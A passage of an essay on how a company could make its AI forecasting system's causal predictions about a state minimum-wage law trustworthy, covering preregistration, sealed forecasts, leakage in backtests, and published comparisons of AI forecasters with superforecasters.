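Hanson replies in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that the bias arises only if traders set a price, new information then arrives, and someone decides after that. In the Manifold game, the organizer revealed coin B's true nature 24 hours before the market closed, and Dynomight concedes that the closing prices were sound. Hanson would therefore announce the time of the decision, use the prices from just before the decision, and let people with inside knowledge trade. If nobody knows when the decision will come, he would run a separate market before each possible decision time, with "wait"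 as one of the options.

The invented economy shows why this works. Just before the vote, everyone knows whether the state's economy is strong, so the forecasts are either 20% with the law and 10% without it, or 40% and 30%. The gap is 10 points either way because the vote no longer reveals anything about the economy. The company can do the same by running its system again just before the vote, using everything the legislators have seen. If the legislators have unpublished tax receipts that the system lacks, some of the bias will remain.

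Writers disagree about how much the remaining objection matters. Dynomight would treat the prices as evidence to read skeptically, like any other observational statistic, and wants more such markets. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that confusing conditional with causal probability is enough by itself to cripple futarchy.

### Lotteries and staggered starts

Choosing the policy at random removes the bias altogether, because a lottery's result gives no information about the economy. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson recalls an early version in which officials roll two dice and, if both show one, flip a coin to decide the policy. Traders would bet only on what happens in those cases. His newer, less burdensome suggestion is to randomly reject about 5% of the changes that would otherwise go ahead.

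In the example, 80% of the states that vote for the bill have strong economies, so those that lose the law in the lottery have a risk of 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%. The states that vote for it and keep it have a risk of 24%, and the 10-point gap is the law's true effect. But a market that takes bets on every state without the law would mix the few that lost it in the lottery with the many that voted no, so its price would only move from 26% to 25.4%. A commenter on Hanson's post asked whether the market would have to be conditional on the random rejection, and in this example it would.

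Few legislatures would cancel a law by lottery after passing it, but they might accept a lottery over when it takes effect. Every county would get the raise to $14, with a randomly chosen half getting it in January 2028 and the rest a year later. The company could then forecast whether restaurant employment between December 2027 and December 2028 will grow at least 2 percentage points less in the early counties than in the late ones. One published data series would be enough to check the forecast, because it would cover counties with and without the raise over the same period.

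The design has weaknesses that both camps should discuss before the draw. Diners and workers cross county lines, which would exaggerate the effect if business moved from early counties to late ones. Owners in the late counties know the raise is coming and may cut jobs in advance, which would hide some of the effect. With about ten counties in each group, one large closure could swing the result. Supporters of the raise may object to making half the state's low-paid workers wait a year.

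### Preregister the comparison

If there's no lottery, someone has to estimate what would have happened on the path that wasn't observed, usually by comparing the state with others that didn't raise their minimum wage. Dube's 32 ways of analyzing the California data gave results ranging from clear job losses to clear gains. A camp that can choose among them after seeing the results can always find one it likes, so the camps should choose the method beforehand.

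In January 2017, Clemens and Strain published a study of the short-run effects of the US minimum wage increases of the 2010s, along with the statistical models they would apply as later data came out. They divided the states into four groups by type of minimum wage policy and committed to comparing large increases with small ones. Their paper *The Heterogeneous Effects of Large and Small Minimum Wage Changes* (2024), which used data up to 2019, found that large increases had cut employment among people with little experience and education by just over 2.5 percentage points, while small increases had an average effect of about zero. *The Heterogeneous Effects of Large and Small Minimum Wage Changes on Hours* (2026) applied the same plan to working time and found that large increases cut it by just under an hour a week in the same group.

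Michael Strain works at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, so supporters of a wage bill might suspect him and Clemens of picking a method that finds job losses. Their commitment partly addresses that suspicion, because it kept them from adjusting the models to suit the data for 2016 to 2019. However, they had already seen the data for earlier years when they chose the models.

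Clemens and Strain defend this compromise on practical grounds. A plan written before any data exist has to guess which methods will suit a new situation, and it tends to cover only the first year or two. Neumark and Yen (2021), in *Effects of Recent Minimum Wage Policies in California and Nationwide*, followed a stricter plan for two years of city and national data and got mixed results. They found a hint of job losses in California cities and some evidence of losses nationally among teenagers, but not among young adults or high school dropouts. A plan also cannot anticipate everything. Clemens and Strain's plan ends before the Covid-19 pandemic, a shock they say they could not have specified in advance. They also published two sets of estimates, one that follows the original plan exactly and one with refinements the plan had allowed for, and the two were very similar.

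In the wage dispute, the two camps could agree on six comparison states and define the law's estimated effect as the state's percentage change in restaurant employment minus the average change in those six. If employment falls by 1% in the state and rises by an average of 1.5% in the others, the company's original question, about a 2% fall, resolves as "no", but the estimated effect is a loss of 2.5 percentage points. Supporters and opponents can each forecast that estimate, and the rival system that predicts no effect will no longer get the same score as the company's.

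The camps should first test the rule on past years in which none of the seven states raised its minimum wage. If it shows an "effect" of 2% or more in four out of ten of those years, it is too noisy to settle their disagreement. Even a good rule only estimates the effect, so a forecaster can score well by predicting the rule's errors. The company should publish its forecast of the estimate next to its forecast of the job count and explain the difference.

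### How well language models forecast experiments

Randomized trials are a better test, since they measure outcomes both with and without the intervention. A company that wants people to trust its system's causal claims can show how well the system predicts trial results before they come out.

Much of this research began with GPT-4. In a 2024 working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had the model answer as representative samples of Americans in 70 survey experiments. They compared the answers of simulated people who did and didn't get each treatment, and the simulated effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones. The finished paper, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, appeared in *Nature* in 2026 and found the model about as accurate as pooled human forecasts.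 Correlations were lower in a second set of 15 very large studies.

Correlation measures whether a model ranks effects correctly but ignores their size. The economist Steve Bickley points out in a commentary on the *Nature* paper that GPT-4's estimates were about twice as large as the real effects. A system with the same fault could correctly predict that a $4 raise eliminates more jobs than a $2 raise but overestimate both losses by a factor of two, a serious error when legislators are weighing those losses against higher pay. Combining GPT-4's forecasts with human ones worked better than using either alone.

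Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) then tried to make the simulated people more lifelike. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, they trained models on 2.9 million answers from 210 past experiments. In studies excluded from the training, the best model's answers matched the distribution of human answers 26% better than before the training.

However, realistic simulated answers don't guarantee accurate estimates of a policy's effects. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, used three small language models to simulate 59,508 participants from 62 countries in an experiment on 11 ways to influence climate beliefs and behavior. Compared with simple statistical models fitted to the human data, the language models' errors were only 7% larger for individual answers but 2.1 times as large for the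 effects of the 11 treatments. When Li and Ji chose the prompt that gave the most realistic answers, errors on the effects grew in eight of nine comparisons.

The models were worse at predicting what people do than what they think. Belief in climate change was only weakly correlated with taking action among the real participants (0.11), but the correlation was 0.39 or higher in the simulated data. A model might similarly rely too much on what restaurant owners say about minimum wages when predicting whether they will cut staff. The models were small and already dated, so newer ones may do better.

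Questions about interactions, in which the size of one effect depends on something else, are also harder to forecast. One example is whether a minimum wage does more damage in a weak economy. According to a review of earlier work in *The AI interviewer*, GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects in 154 psychology experiments but only 47% of the interactions. Simulated groups have had some success in predicting the direction of effects. In Zhu, Hu and colleagues' *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026), which covers foreign-policy decisions, treatments moved simulated and human groups the same way in five of six comparisons.

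The best evidence on current models comes from *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt 2026). Vivalt gave models the registered plans of economic studies and asked them to predict the size of each effect, without simulating participants or using the web. The main sample has 1,459 effects from 36 papers that first appeared after the models' training data ended. On the 862 newest effects, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers.

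The models also estimated their own uncertainty fairly well. Vivalt asked each one for a range that should contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained the result between 75% and 83% of the time, and errors tended to be larger when the ranges were wider. The company could publish such a range for the law's effect alongside its single probability, to show legislators how large the loss might be.

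Vivalt's sample makes forecasting easier in some respects. It includes only studies with detailed plans and results that matched a question closely, and models tended to do better when the plan was longer. Only two of the papers, on school phone bans and on limits to buying sugary drinks with food stamps, studied policies without randomization, and they supplied fewer than 4% of the questions. A good score on trials is therefore evidence that a system can reason about causes, but it is weaker evidence that the system can forecast the results of a statewide law whose effects economists still dispute. Forecasts for the staggered counties would be a much closer test of that ability.

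### Professors and the public

People's forecasts of experiments show what expectations the company's audience is likely to have. In *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy* (2026), Grewenig, Gründler and colleagues asked 127 economics professors and about 6,200 German adults to predict the results of a survey experiment on school spending, which had 3,133 participants. Among participants who weren't told the current level of spending, 77% wanted it raised. The professors guessed 65% on average, and the public guessed 47%. The professors also predicted more accurately how information about current spending would change that share.

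Specializing in the economics of education made little difference to the professors' accuracy. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, studied a larger set of 53,298 forecasts for 100 research projects and also found that expertise in a field didn't improve accuracy. More confident people did worse, and forecasters on average expected larger effects than the studies found. This overestimation matters in the wage dispute because both camps have an interest in making the law's effects sound large.

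Grewenig and colleagues also tried to improve the public's guesses by offering one euro for a correct answer and by telling people that 78% had favored higher spending in a similar survey in 2019. Both helped, but the 78% figure, which was almost exactly right, raised the average guess only from 47% to 53%. Most of the gap remained even though the figure came from a survey, with no party or company to distrust.

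## Register the forecast before the outcome can be known

Suppose the wage bill passes, restaurant employment holds up, and in 2029 the company announces that its system had given a 2% fall only a 30% chance. An opponent can ask whether the company made that forecast before the vote, and whether it made others that it has since deleted. Preregistration lets the company answer both questions. The forecaster fixes the forecast, its method and its resolution criteria, and deposits them with someone else, before anyone can know the outcome.

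The drawback is having to wait until 2029. A company that wants a score sooner might prefer a backtest, which scores a system on events that have already happened while trying to hide their outcomes from it. The company could run its system on every state minimum-wage increase since 2010 and have a score within days.

### How outcomes leak into backtests

The usual way to hide outcomes is to limit searches to pages from before a certain date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 393 resolved Metaculus questions, using the day each question opened as the cut-off. At least one page directly revealed the answer for 41% of the questions with Google's date filter and 55% with DuckDuckGo's.

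Some pages keep their original date while their contents change. For a question about North Korean missile launches with a 2021 cut-off, Google returned a database that dated from 2017 but listed launches up to 2023. The text of a 2016 article on the same subject contained no later information, but a box of related stories beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023. Another page gave 2020 as its last update and described Finland joining NATO in 2023. A timeline of US–Iran conflict that ran to 2025 answered a question about whether there would be a war by 2024, because it listed none. In a backtest of the wage system, an online chart of restaurant jobs would leak later data like the missile database, because the page may be years old while its figures run to last month.

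El Lahib and colleagues then had an LLM forecast 93 questions whose answers the search had found. Its average Brier score was 0.242 with clean pages, barely better than answering 50% every time, and 0.108 with the pages that leaked most. The same LLM had judged which pages leaked, so it may have made the same misreadings in both roles, but misreadings alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

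Search services built for AI have the same problem. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) saved what several of them returned while questions were still open, then reran the searches on 60 questions after the outcomes were known. Even with date filters on, the new results essentially revealed the outcome for 43% to 92% of the questions, depending on the service. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 0.224 using one service's saved results and 0.080 using the filtered results from the service that leaked most. Only 37% of the documents in the study had a date for a filter to check.

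Even if a date filter works perfectly, search results can leak information about later events, because today's search engine ranks the old pages. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) searched for "wuhan" with a cut-off of December 2018, a year before the Covid-19 pandemic, and the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology.

The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. A system given this question in a 2025 backtest can infer that the answer is no, because a yes could not have been known yet. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published data set, and at least 10% in another, were easy to answer this way.

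The model's own memory is harder to inspect. Developers publish a cut-off date for a model's training data, but Paleka and colleagues treat those dates as approximate. OpenAI's GPT-4o, with a stated cut-off of October 2023, responded that it had no information about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When the researchers told it that its cut-off was November, it gave the correct date of their November 15 meeting. The answer may have been a guess, since newspapers were already discussing a visit in October.

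A little memory can improve a score a lot. Suppose a system with no memory of the outcome would give 30% to a fall that did happen, for a Brier score of 0.49. If a faint memory of the news moves it halfway to the truth, it answers 65% and scores 0.12, gaining three-quarters of the improvement it would get from remembering the outcome perfectly. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, derive this result and show that the standard check for memorization, which looks for better scores on older questions, is unreliable. Four of the five leading models they tested showed this pattern on questions that had all resolved after their training ended, so they could not have memorized any answers. They did better on the older questions because they knew more about the period close to their training.

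Researchers have several defenses against leaked outcomes. Murphy filtered search results by date, used an LLM to screen them for leaks, limited the dates that data tools could return, and blocked the pages that settle each question. Tao and colleagues' method is stronger, because a page saved while a question was open can't contain the outcome. Zhang and Stadie correct the score by comparing the model with a similar one that can't have seen the answers, or by looking for a sudden change in accuracy at a known training cut-off. They found one clear sign of leakage in leading models and no significant leakage in five others whose scores had hinted at it.

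Backtests with these defenses help the company's engineers tell whether a change improved the system. But opponents of the bill would have to trust the company to have applied each defense properly and not to have adjusted the system until the score looked good, which is easy when the answers are already known. A live forecast requires much less trust. If the restaurant association's auditor has a copy of the forecast in March 2027, the company can't have used the actual job count for December 2028 to make it.

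### What the record must hold

The table is a full record for the wage forecast. As elsewhere in the example, the details are invented.

| Item | Entry | Abuse it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Will employment in the state's restaurants and bars be at least 2% lower in December 2028 than in December 2027? | Rewording the question after the result |
| Condition | Forecast A assumes that the state raises its general minimum wage to $14 in January 2028, and forecast B that it stays at $12 through December 2028. If the state does anything else, neither counts. Both are causal probabilities. | Arguing later that the law was, or wasn't, the one in the forecast |
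| Resolution criteria | The Bureau of Labor Statistics series "Food Services and Drinking Places" for the state, without seasonal adjustment, using the annual revision of early 2029 for both months. A fall of exactly 2% counts as yes. | Choosing between early and revised figures |
| Fallback | If the Bureau drops the series, use its count from employers' unemployment insurance records for the same months. If neither source has both figures by December 31, 2029, the question is void. | Picking a convenient substitute, or voiding the question after a bad result |
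| Model version | Release 4.2 of the company's system, with the exact dated version of each LLM in it | Crediting the forecast to a different system |
| Prompt | Full text attached, including standing instructions. It doesn't mention the client. | Trying many prompts and keeping the one with the most welcome answer |
| Search | Names of the search services, a cut-off of midnight on February 28, 2027, and a saved copy of every page | Adding later evidence or hiding unwelcome evidence |
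| Runs | 16 for each condition, combined by a plain average and rounded to a whole percentage. The log shows all 32 results. | Rerunning until the number suits, or dropping outliers |
| Probability | A: 30%. B: 20%. | Claiming later to have meant something else |
| Date | March 1, 2027, confirmed by the registry | Backdating |
| Planned updates | One, at noon on the day before the final vote, by the same method. The March forecast stays in the record. | Replacing a poor early forecast with a better late one |
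| Disputes | The arbiter whom both camps chose decides. The company has no vote. | Grading one's own forecast |
| Other deposits | None on this question. The company will publish the result whatever it is. | Dropping failures |

The forecast of the law's estimated effect, which compares the state with six others, needs its own record that names the six.

The company should deposit the method first, then run the system, then deposit the probabilities and the log. If it deposited everything at the end, it could repeat the 16 runs many times and register the batch it liked best. With the 20-point scatter that Murphy saw, an average of 16 runs has a standard error of 5 points. The lowest of ten such averages would typically be about 8 points too low, so if the system's long-run average were 30%, the company could register about 22%, close to the supporters' figure. The company could still rehearse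 in private before depositing its method. The best protection against that is for the two auditors to start the final runs themselves.

A registration can easily omit the search service, though it can matter more than the model. When Tao and colleagues gave Gemini 3.8 Flash the results of four different services, its Brier score varied by up to 0.043. When they gave four different models one service's results, the scores varied by 0.027. About four in five of the web addresses appeared in only one service's results.

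Someone also has to compare the record with what the company did. *The effect of preregistration on trust in empirical research findings* (Field, Wagenmakers and colleagues, 2020) cites a review of 27 preregistered studies, none of which had kept completely to its plan. *Preregistration in practice* compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar unregistered ones and did not find that the preregistered ones reported fewer positive results, as had been expected. In Bayesian Spectacles' *On the Beauty of Publishing an Ugly Registered Report*, Field points out that preregistration is especially open to cheating because nobody scrutinizes the documents. In the wage dispute, the two auditors can do this checking if the company gives them the log and the saved pages.

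### Sealing a forecast without hiding its date

Sometimes the company needs to prove when it made a forecast without showing the number. In the collaboration between the two camps, for example, everyone commits to a first forecast before seeing anyone else's. Sealing a forecast in this way also keeps it from influencing the outcome.

The tool for this is a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a widely used one, produces 64 characters. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing a single digit gives a completely different one. SHA-256 is designed to prevent anyone from working back from the fingerprint to the file or finding two files with the same fingerprint.

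1. The company writes the record and adds a long random string at the end.
2. It computes the fingerprint of the whole file and sends it to the registry, the arbiter and both auditors, who each note the date.
3. When the time comes to open the forecast, the company publishes the file, including the random string.
4. Anyone can compute the fingerprint of that file and check that it matches.

Without the random string, anyone could work out the sealed forecast early. Suppose the company has published everything in the record except the two probabilities. If they are whole percentages, there are only 101 × 101 = 10,201 possible pairs. A lobbyist could put each pair into the file, compute the fingerprints, and find the match in under a second. A string of 32 random letters and digits has more than 10⁵⁷ possible values, which is far too many to try. The company has to keep the string safe, because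 it can't prove what it forecast without it.

A receipt from people the company doesn't control shows that the file existed by the date of the receipt. The fingerprint doesn't contain a date, and a date typed inside the file proves nothing. To show that the file isn't older than the company claims, the company can include something nobody could have known earlier, such as the previous day's closing value of a stock index. That would stop it from passing off last year's forecast as new.

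Even with dated seals, the company could easily cheat by depositing two sealed forecasts, one of 30% and one of 70%, and opening whichever turned out better. If employment falls by 2%, it opens the 70% forecast, and if not, it opens the 30% forecast. Its Brier score is 0.09 either way. A company with no forecasting ability could do this on every question and report an average of 0.09, about half the 0.176 that prediction-market prices scored on Tao and colleagues' questions.

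The registry can prevent this by publishing, while the forecasts are still sealed, how many each forecaster has deposited on each question. It should also set a deadline for opening them and give any that stay sealed the worst possible score, 1. The company would then have to open both forecasts, for an average score of 0.29, which is worse than answering 50% every time. The question must also be public from the start, or the company could claim that an embarrassing forecast was about something else.

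Counting the company's deposited forecasts won't reveal all of them if it can deposit others under another name or with another registry. In the wage dispute, the arbiter can solve this by accepting one sealed forecast from each named participant and announcing that no others count.

### Bright Line Watch's forecasts of American democracy

In the summer of 2026, Bright Line Watch, a research group that has surveyed political scientists about American democracy since 2017, published AI forecasts about threats to American democracy. *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) covers 39 questions that the group launched on Metaculus in December 2025. Each asks whether a threat, such as the president suspending habeas corpus, will occur in 2025–2026 and whether it will occur in 2027–2028. The AI forecasts came from the companies Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch. Bright Line Watch compared them with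 Metaculus forecasts and, on six questions, with those of 568 political scientists.

The questions and outcomes would pass most of the checks in the wage record. Metaculus hosts the exact wording and fine print and declares the results, so the publisher doesn't grade the forecasts. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) gives each system's reasoning as supplied, apart from formatting. It also keeps resolved and annulled questions in view, including two that a publisher could have quietly deleted to look good. Metaculus annulled one, about merger approvals, after checking earlier mergers that Preseen and FutureSearch had cited as possibly counting and finding that the question misstated the roles of two government agencies. It had resolved the other, about military deployments, as yes by mistake, then annulled and relaunched it.

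The methods are much harder to check. The report and the notes to the forecasts identify the three systems by company but omit the model versions, prompts and number of runs, so a reader can't tell whether a probability came from one run, an average of many or the most striking of several.

Bright Line Watch discloses that the forecasts date from different times. Mantic's are from June 16, Preseen's from July 8 and 21, FutureSearch's from July 7 to 27, and Metaculus's from August 11. Metaculus forecasters therefore had eight weeks more news than Mantic, which makes any comparison of their accuracy unfair to Mantic. For the AI forecasts, readers mostly have to trust the dates Bright Line Watch gives. The forecast page lists August 11 as its last update but also mentions a check on August 19. This small inconsistency shows why a publisher's date is weaker evidence than a registry's receipt.

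Some of the forecasts concerned events that had already happened. One question asked whether a senior military leader would join an election campaign within a set time after leaving active duty. Nancy Lacore, a former vice admiral, had done so in January, but Metaculus hadn't yet resolved the question. Preseen gave a probability of 100% and FutureSearch 99%, while Mantic gave 24% and Metaculus forecasters 7%. Metaculus then resolved the question as yes. Preseen and FutureSearch had done excellent research, but scoring their answers as predictions would reward them for finding out what had already happened.

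This affected the whole comparison. For 2025–2026, the correlation between the Metaculus forecasts and the middle AI forecast was only 0.30. Bright Line Watch traces many of the differences to disagreement over whether past events met the criteria. For 2027–2028, when none of the events could have happened yet, the correlation was 0.88. The wage question avoids the problem because its period begins nine months after the March forecast.

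Wording caused trouble even for well-informed forecasters. Asked whether the administration would alter or delay a major economic indicator in 2025–2026, FutureSearch gave 85% and Mantic 14%. Their reasoning differed on points such as whether a delay caused by a government shutdown counts. The wage record's fallback already covers late data, and the arbiter could also ask each forecaster to state how they read the criteria before submitting a number.

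### Does registration make readers trust a forecast more?

Field and colleagues tested whether preregistration makes researchers trust a result more. They emailed about 9,000 psychology researchers, and 654 completed the study. Each read about an invented experiment in which caffeine made people worse at mentally rotating objects. Some read that the researcher had posted a detailed plan online beforehand, others that a journal had reviewed and accepted the plan before the experiment, and the rest that the paper mentioned no earlier plan. They then rated their trust in the result from 1 to 9.

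A pilot with simpler materials had strongly favored preregistration. In the full study, 68% of participants failed questions about what they had just read, leaving 209 for the main analysis. Their ratings favored a statistical model with no preregistration effect by nearly 3 to 1, which is too weak to settle whether there is one. Among all 654 participants, preregistered studies received an average rating of 5.3 and the others 4.9, but the analysis again slightly favored no effect.

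Nearly nine in ten people who had read about a posted plan failed the check. The questions may have confused them, but some probably never noticed the plan, even though they were professional researchers. A line at the bottom of a press release saying the company registered its forecast may have no effect.

A newer experiment, *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements* (Wiechert, de Groot and colleagues, 2026), got a clearer null result. About 90 people with doctorates and about 90 without read invented criminal cases, each with a summary of memory research that pointed towards the suspect's innocence. Both groups found the research more reliable when it had about 1,000 participants than when it had about 10, but preregistration made no difference. Neither sample size nor preregistration changed how guilty they thought the suspect was. If legislators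 behave similarly, they could come to think better of the company's methods and still vote as they had planned.

Other studies are more encouraging about openness in general. Wiechert and colleagues cite three experiments by Song and colleagues in which both academics and the public rated researchers who followed open-science practices as more reliable. In other work they cite, badges for open practices raised trust among students and academics but had weaker effects on the public. Sharing data, materials and code increased trust in two large German samples, but later results were less consistent. Preregistration may have contributed little to these effects.

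Talking about reform can also backfire. *No harm in being self-corrective* (2021) describes one study in which practices such as preregistration and open data had no effect on the public's trust in psychology, and another in which people trusted the field less after learning about proposed reforms. This may be because they were surprised that such practices weren't already standard. A company that announces it has started registering its forecasts might likewise make people wonder about its earlier ones.

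The participants in these studies were scientists, students and members of the public, and most of them were judging psychology. None of the experiments tested how people respond to a registered forecast from a source they see as a political opponent. Registration might do less for such readers, who may discount even clear evidence of competence, as participants did in Marks and colleagues' experiment with shapes. It might also do more, because it answers opponents' likely charge that the company picked its number after the fact. For now, the best reason to register is that the restaurant association's auditor can check the record and report to members who would never read it themselves.

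The company can test the direct effect in its own survey by adding a sentence about the registration to a random half of the forecasts participants see, then asking them whether they noticed it. With 520 people in each camp, the comparison could detect an effect of just under 0.3 standard deviations.

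## Keep a public track record and show what it proves

As outcomes arrive, the company's registered forecasts become a track record, the complete set of its past forecasts with their outcomes and scores. This record is its best answer to people who think nobody can forecast jobs a year ahead. But a useful record takes years to build, and until then the company will probably point to public tests in which AI systems match superforecasters.

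### How accurate AI forecasters are now

Metaculus runs the FutureEval tournaments, in which forecasting bots compete with ten of its professional forecasters. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions that resolved between January and May, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The professionals answered 99 of those questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots. It then combined the ten best bots into one team and the professionals into another. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

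| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals | Professionals' lead statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

The best individual humans are still slightly ahead. Wilson reports that nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in the spring, and four did in the summer. The result also applies only to the best bots, since a team of all 274 bots entered in the summer scored −12.1.

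The Metaculus Cup is open to humans and bots. In the spring of 2026, humans took the top two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third. According to Astral Codex Ten, Metaculus forecasters then gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer cup. Bots took first and second place, and AFP reported the result in October as the first win for AI. One cup has only about 50 questions, so luck matters a lot. Partway through the summer, only two of the spring's top ten humans were in the top ten again. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, compares these results to exhibition matches, despite working with Preseen.

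Companies are most likely to quote the comparison from ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test. In October, Harford reported scores of 68.9 for the typical superforecaster, 68.8 for the best specialized AI system, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for LLMs with no special tuning. A perfect score is 100, and answering 50% to every question scores 50. A forecaster who always gave a 68.9% chance to the outcome that occurred would score 68.9, which corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.097.

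### The dispute over ForecastBench

In July 2026 ForecastBench announced that several AI systems had probably become as accurate as superforecasters. Cassi AI's system came closest to them. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would occur 41% of the time. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. On questions from prediction platforms, Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters.

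Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* appeared a week later. The company sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but its main objection is correct. The superforecasters made their forecasts once, in July 2024, and AI systems have been answering different questions since. The superforecasters also had little chance to update and worked largely alone, although research by the Good Judgment Project found that teams do better. Good Judgment also argues that many of the questions test the use of data more than judgment. For example, one "market question" asked whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

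Good Judgment also cited Metaculus as finding that its professionals had won every season "by a large margin", which wasn't true of the 2026 seasons.

Comparing forecasters who answered different questions requires an adjustment for difficulty. For questions from prediction platforms, the Institute subtracts the Brier score of the market price from the forecaster's own. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the published data, gives the superforecasters a score of 0.083 on the 57 such questions from their round that have resolved, and the market 0.100, so their adjusted score is −0.017. Cassi's is −0.022, on a different set of questions.

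The Institute then converts adjusted scores to the 100-point scale, using the average difficulty of all the market questions in the test. That average rose during 2026, and the superforecasters' published score on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts had not changed. If a company compared its August score with their April score, the comparison would be wrong, and few readers could spot the mistake.

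Dominus also checked whether the mix of questions had helped or hurt the superforecasters' score. The mix could matter because forecasters generally gain most on the market when the market is unsure. Correcting for it barely changed the superforecasters' adjusted score.

The most damaging finding is that most of the entries Dominus examined would have scored better by copying the market price they had been given. ForecastBench gives forecasters the price on each market question as it stood ten days before their forecasts are due. Of the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions, 442 did significantly worse than that price. No entry was demonstrably better than the price after a correction for the number of tests, which is needed because 527 tests would produce a few apparent winners by chance. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Both beat the price without the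 correction, and Dominus thinks it fair to judge them that way because other people had singled them out beforehand.

ForecastBench runs its own basic models with and without the market price. With the price, their median score on market questions was 68.1, below the 70.9 they would have earned by copying it. Without it, their median was 51.5, barely better than answering 50% every time. These models lack the search tools of the specialized systems, so the result is weak evidence about Cassi's system. But a question about restaurant jobs in one state has no market price to copy, so a company that quotes a ForecastBench score should also report how its system scores without market prices.

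Some specialized systems may also be copying market prices. One anonymous entry's forecasts were within half a percentage point of the market price 67% of the time. Dominus points out that being close to the price doesn't show how a system made its forecast, since outside entrants don't publish what their systems were given. The superforecasters had also seen the prices, and one wrote that the current price of 36% was about right.

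The Institute had disclosed most of these weaknesses itself. In its July announcement, it listed the 2024 baseline, warned that the statistical extrapolation "grows less reliable over time", and said the results fit parity better than a win for AI. It had reported in an earlier paper on the test that the best models had all seen the market price. When Dominus asked why the price is the standard for these systems, the Institute explained that the systems have tools that could look it up. It planned a new round of superforecaster forecasts for autumn 2026, and Harford reported in October that it was collecting more human forecasts.

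A separate Financial Times comparison covered Federal Reserve interest rate decisions. According to Good Judgment's summary, an AI system matched the market but did not beat it, and its written reasoning for one meeting described relying heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment says its own superforecasters have beaten the market on these decisions. Flahavan reports in *AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level* that Bridgewater's system did worse than busy prediction markets, but that combining its forecasts with the market price beat the price alone.

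In the wage dispute, this evidence supports only the claim that the best systems are about as good as the best human forecasters on short-term questions, especially ones with plenty of data or a market price. An opponent who doubts the company's own system can reasonably ask to see that system's record.

### How many forecasts it takes to persuade a skeptic

Suppose an opponent gives a 10% chance that the system is sound, meaning that events it puts at 70% happen 70% of the time. The opponent gives the other 90% to the system being slanted, so that those events happen only half the time. Each event that happens is 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 times as likely if the system is sound. Each event that doesn't happen is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 times as likely. After *h* events that happen and *m* that don't, the odds that the system is sound are

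(0.1/0.9) × 1.4^*h* × 0.6^*m*

If 70% of the events do happen, the opponent's belief changes as follows.

| Resolved forecasts of 70% | Happened | Didn't happen | Odds multiplied by | Belief that the system is sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10% |
| 20 | 14 | 6 | 5.2 | 37% |
| 40 | 28 | 12 | 27 | 75% |
| 60 | 42 | 18 | 139 | 94% |

The restaurant question alone would change the opponent's belief very little. The system gives a 30% chance that employment falls by 2% or more if the bill passes, and so a 70% chance that it doesn't. If employment holds up, the opponent's belief rises from 10% to 13%, and if it falls by 2% or more, the belief drops to 6%. Publishing 60 such forecasts at one a month would take five years, and resolving them all would take longer.

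A sound system can also be unlucky. If only 12 of the first 20 events happen, the opponent ends up slightly more skeptical than at the start, and a sound system would do that badly or worse about 23% of the time. A company that expects its first 20 results to win the argument could therefore lose ground even with a good system. After 60 forecasts, the chance that a sound system has still failed to gain any ground drops to about 6%.

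Like the audit for slant, this calculation needs more questions when their outcomes are linked, as they would be if the company asked about restaurant jobs in six states in the same year. A common correction divides the number of questions by 1 + (*k* − 1)*c*, where *k* is the number of questions in each group and *c* is the correlation between their outcomes. With ten groups of six and a correlation of 0.4, the 60 questions count as only 60/3 = 20 independent ones, and the opponent's belief should be about 37% instead of 94%. If the outcomes in each group always matched, the 60 questions would count as ten, and the opponent's belief should be only 20%.

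A real record has the same weakness. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares forecasts for 16 races from the day before the election. The superforecasters' average Brier score was 0.086, against 0.101 for the prediction market Polymarket. The Alaska race was still undecided, but Good Judgment showed that its forecasters would stay ahead whoever won it.

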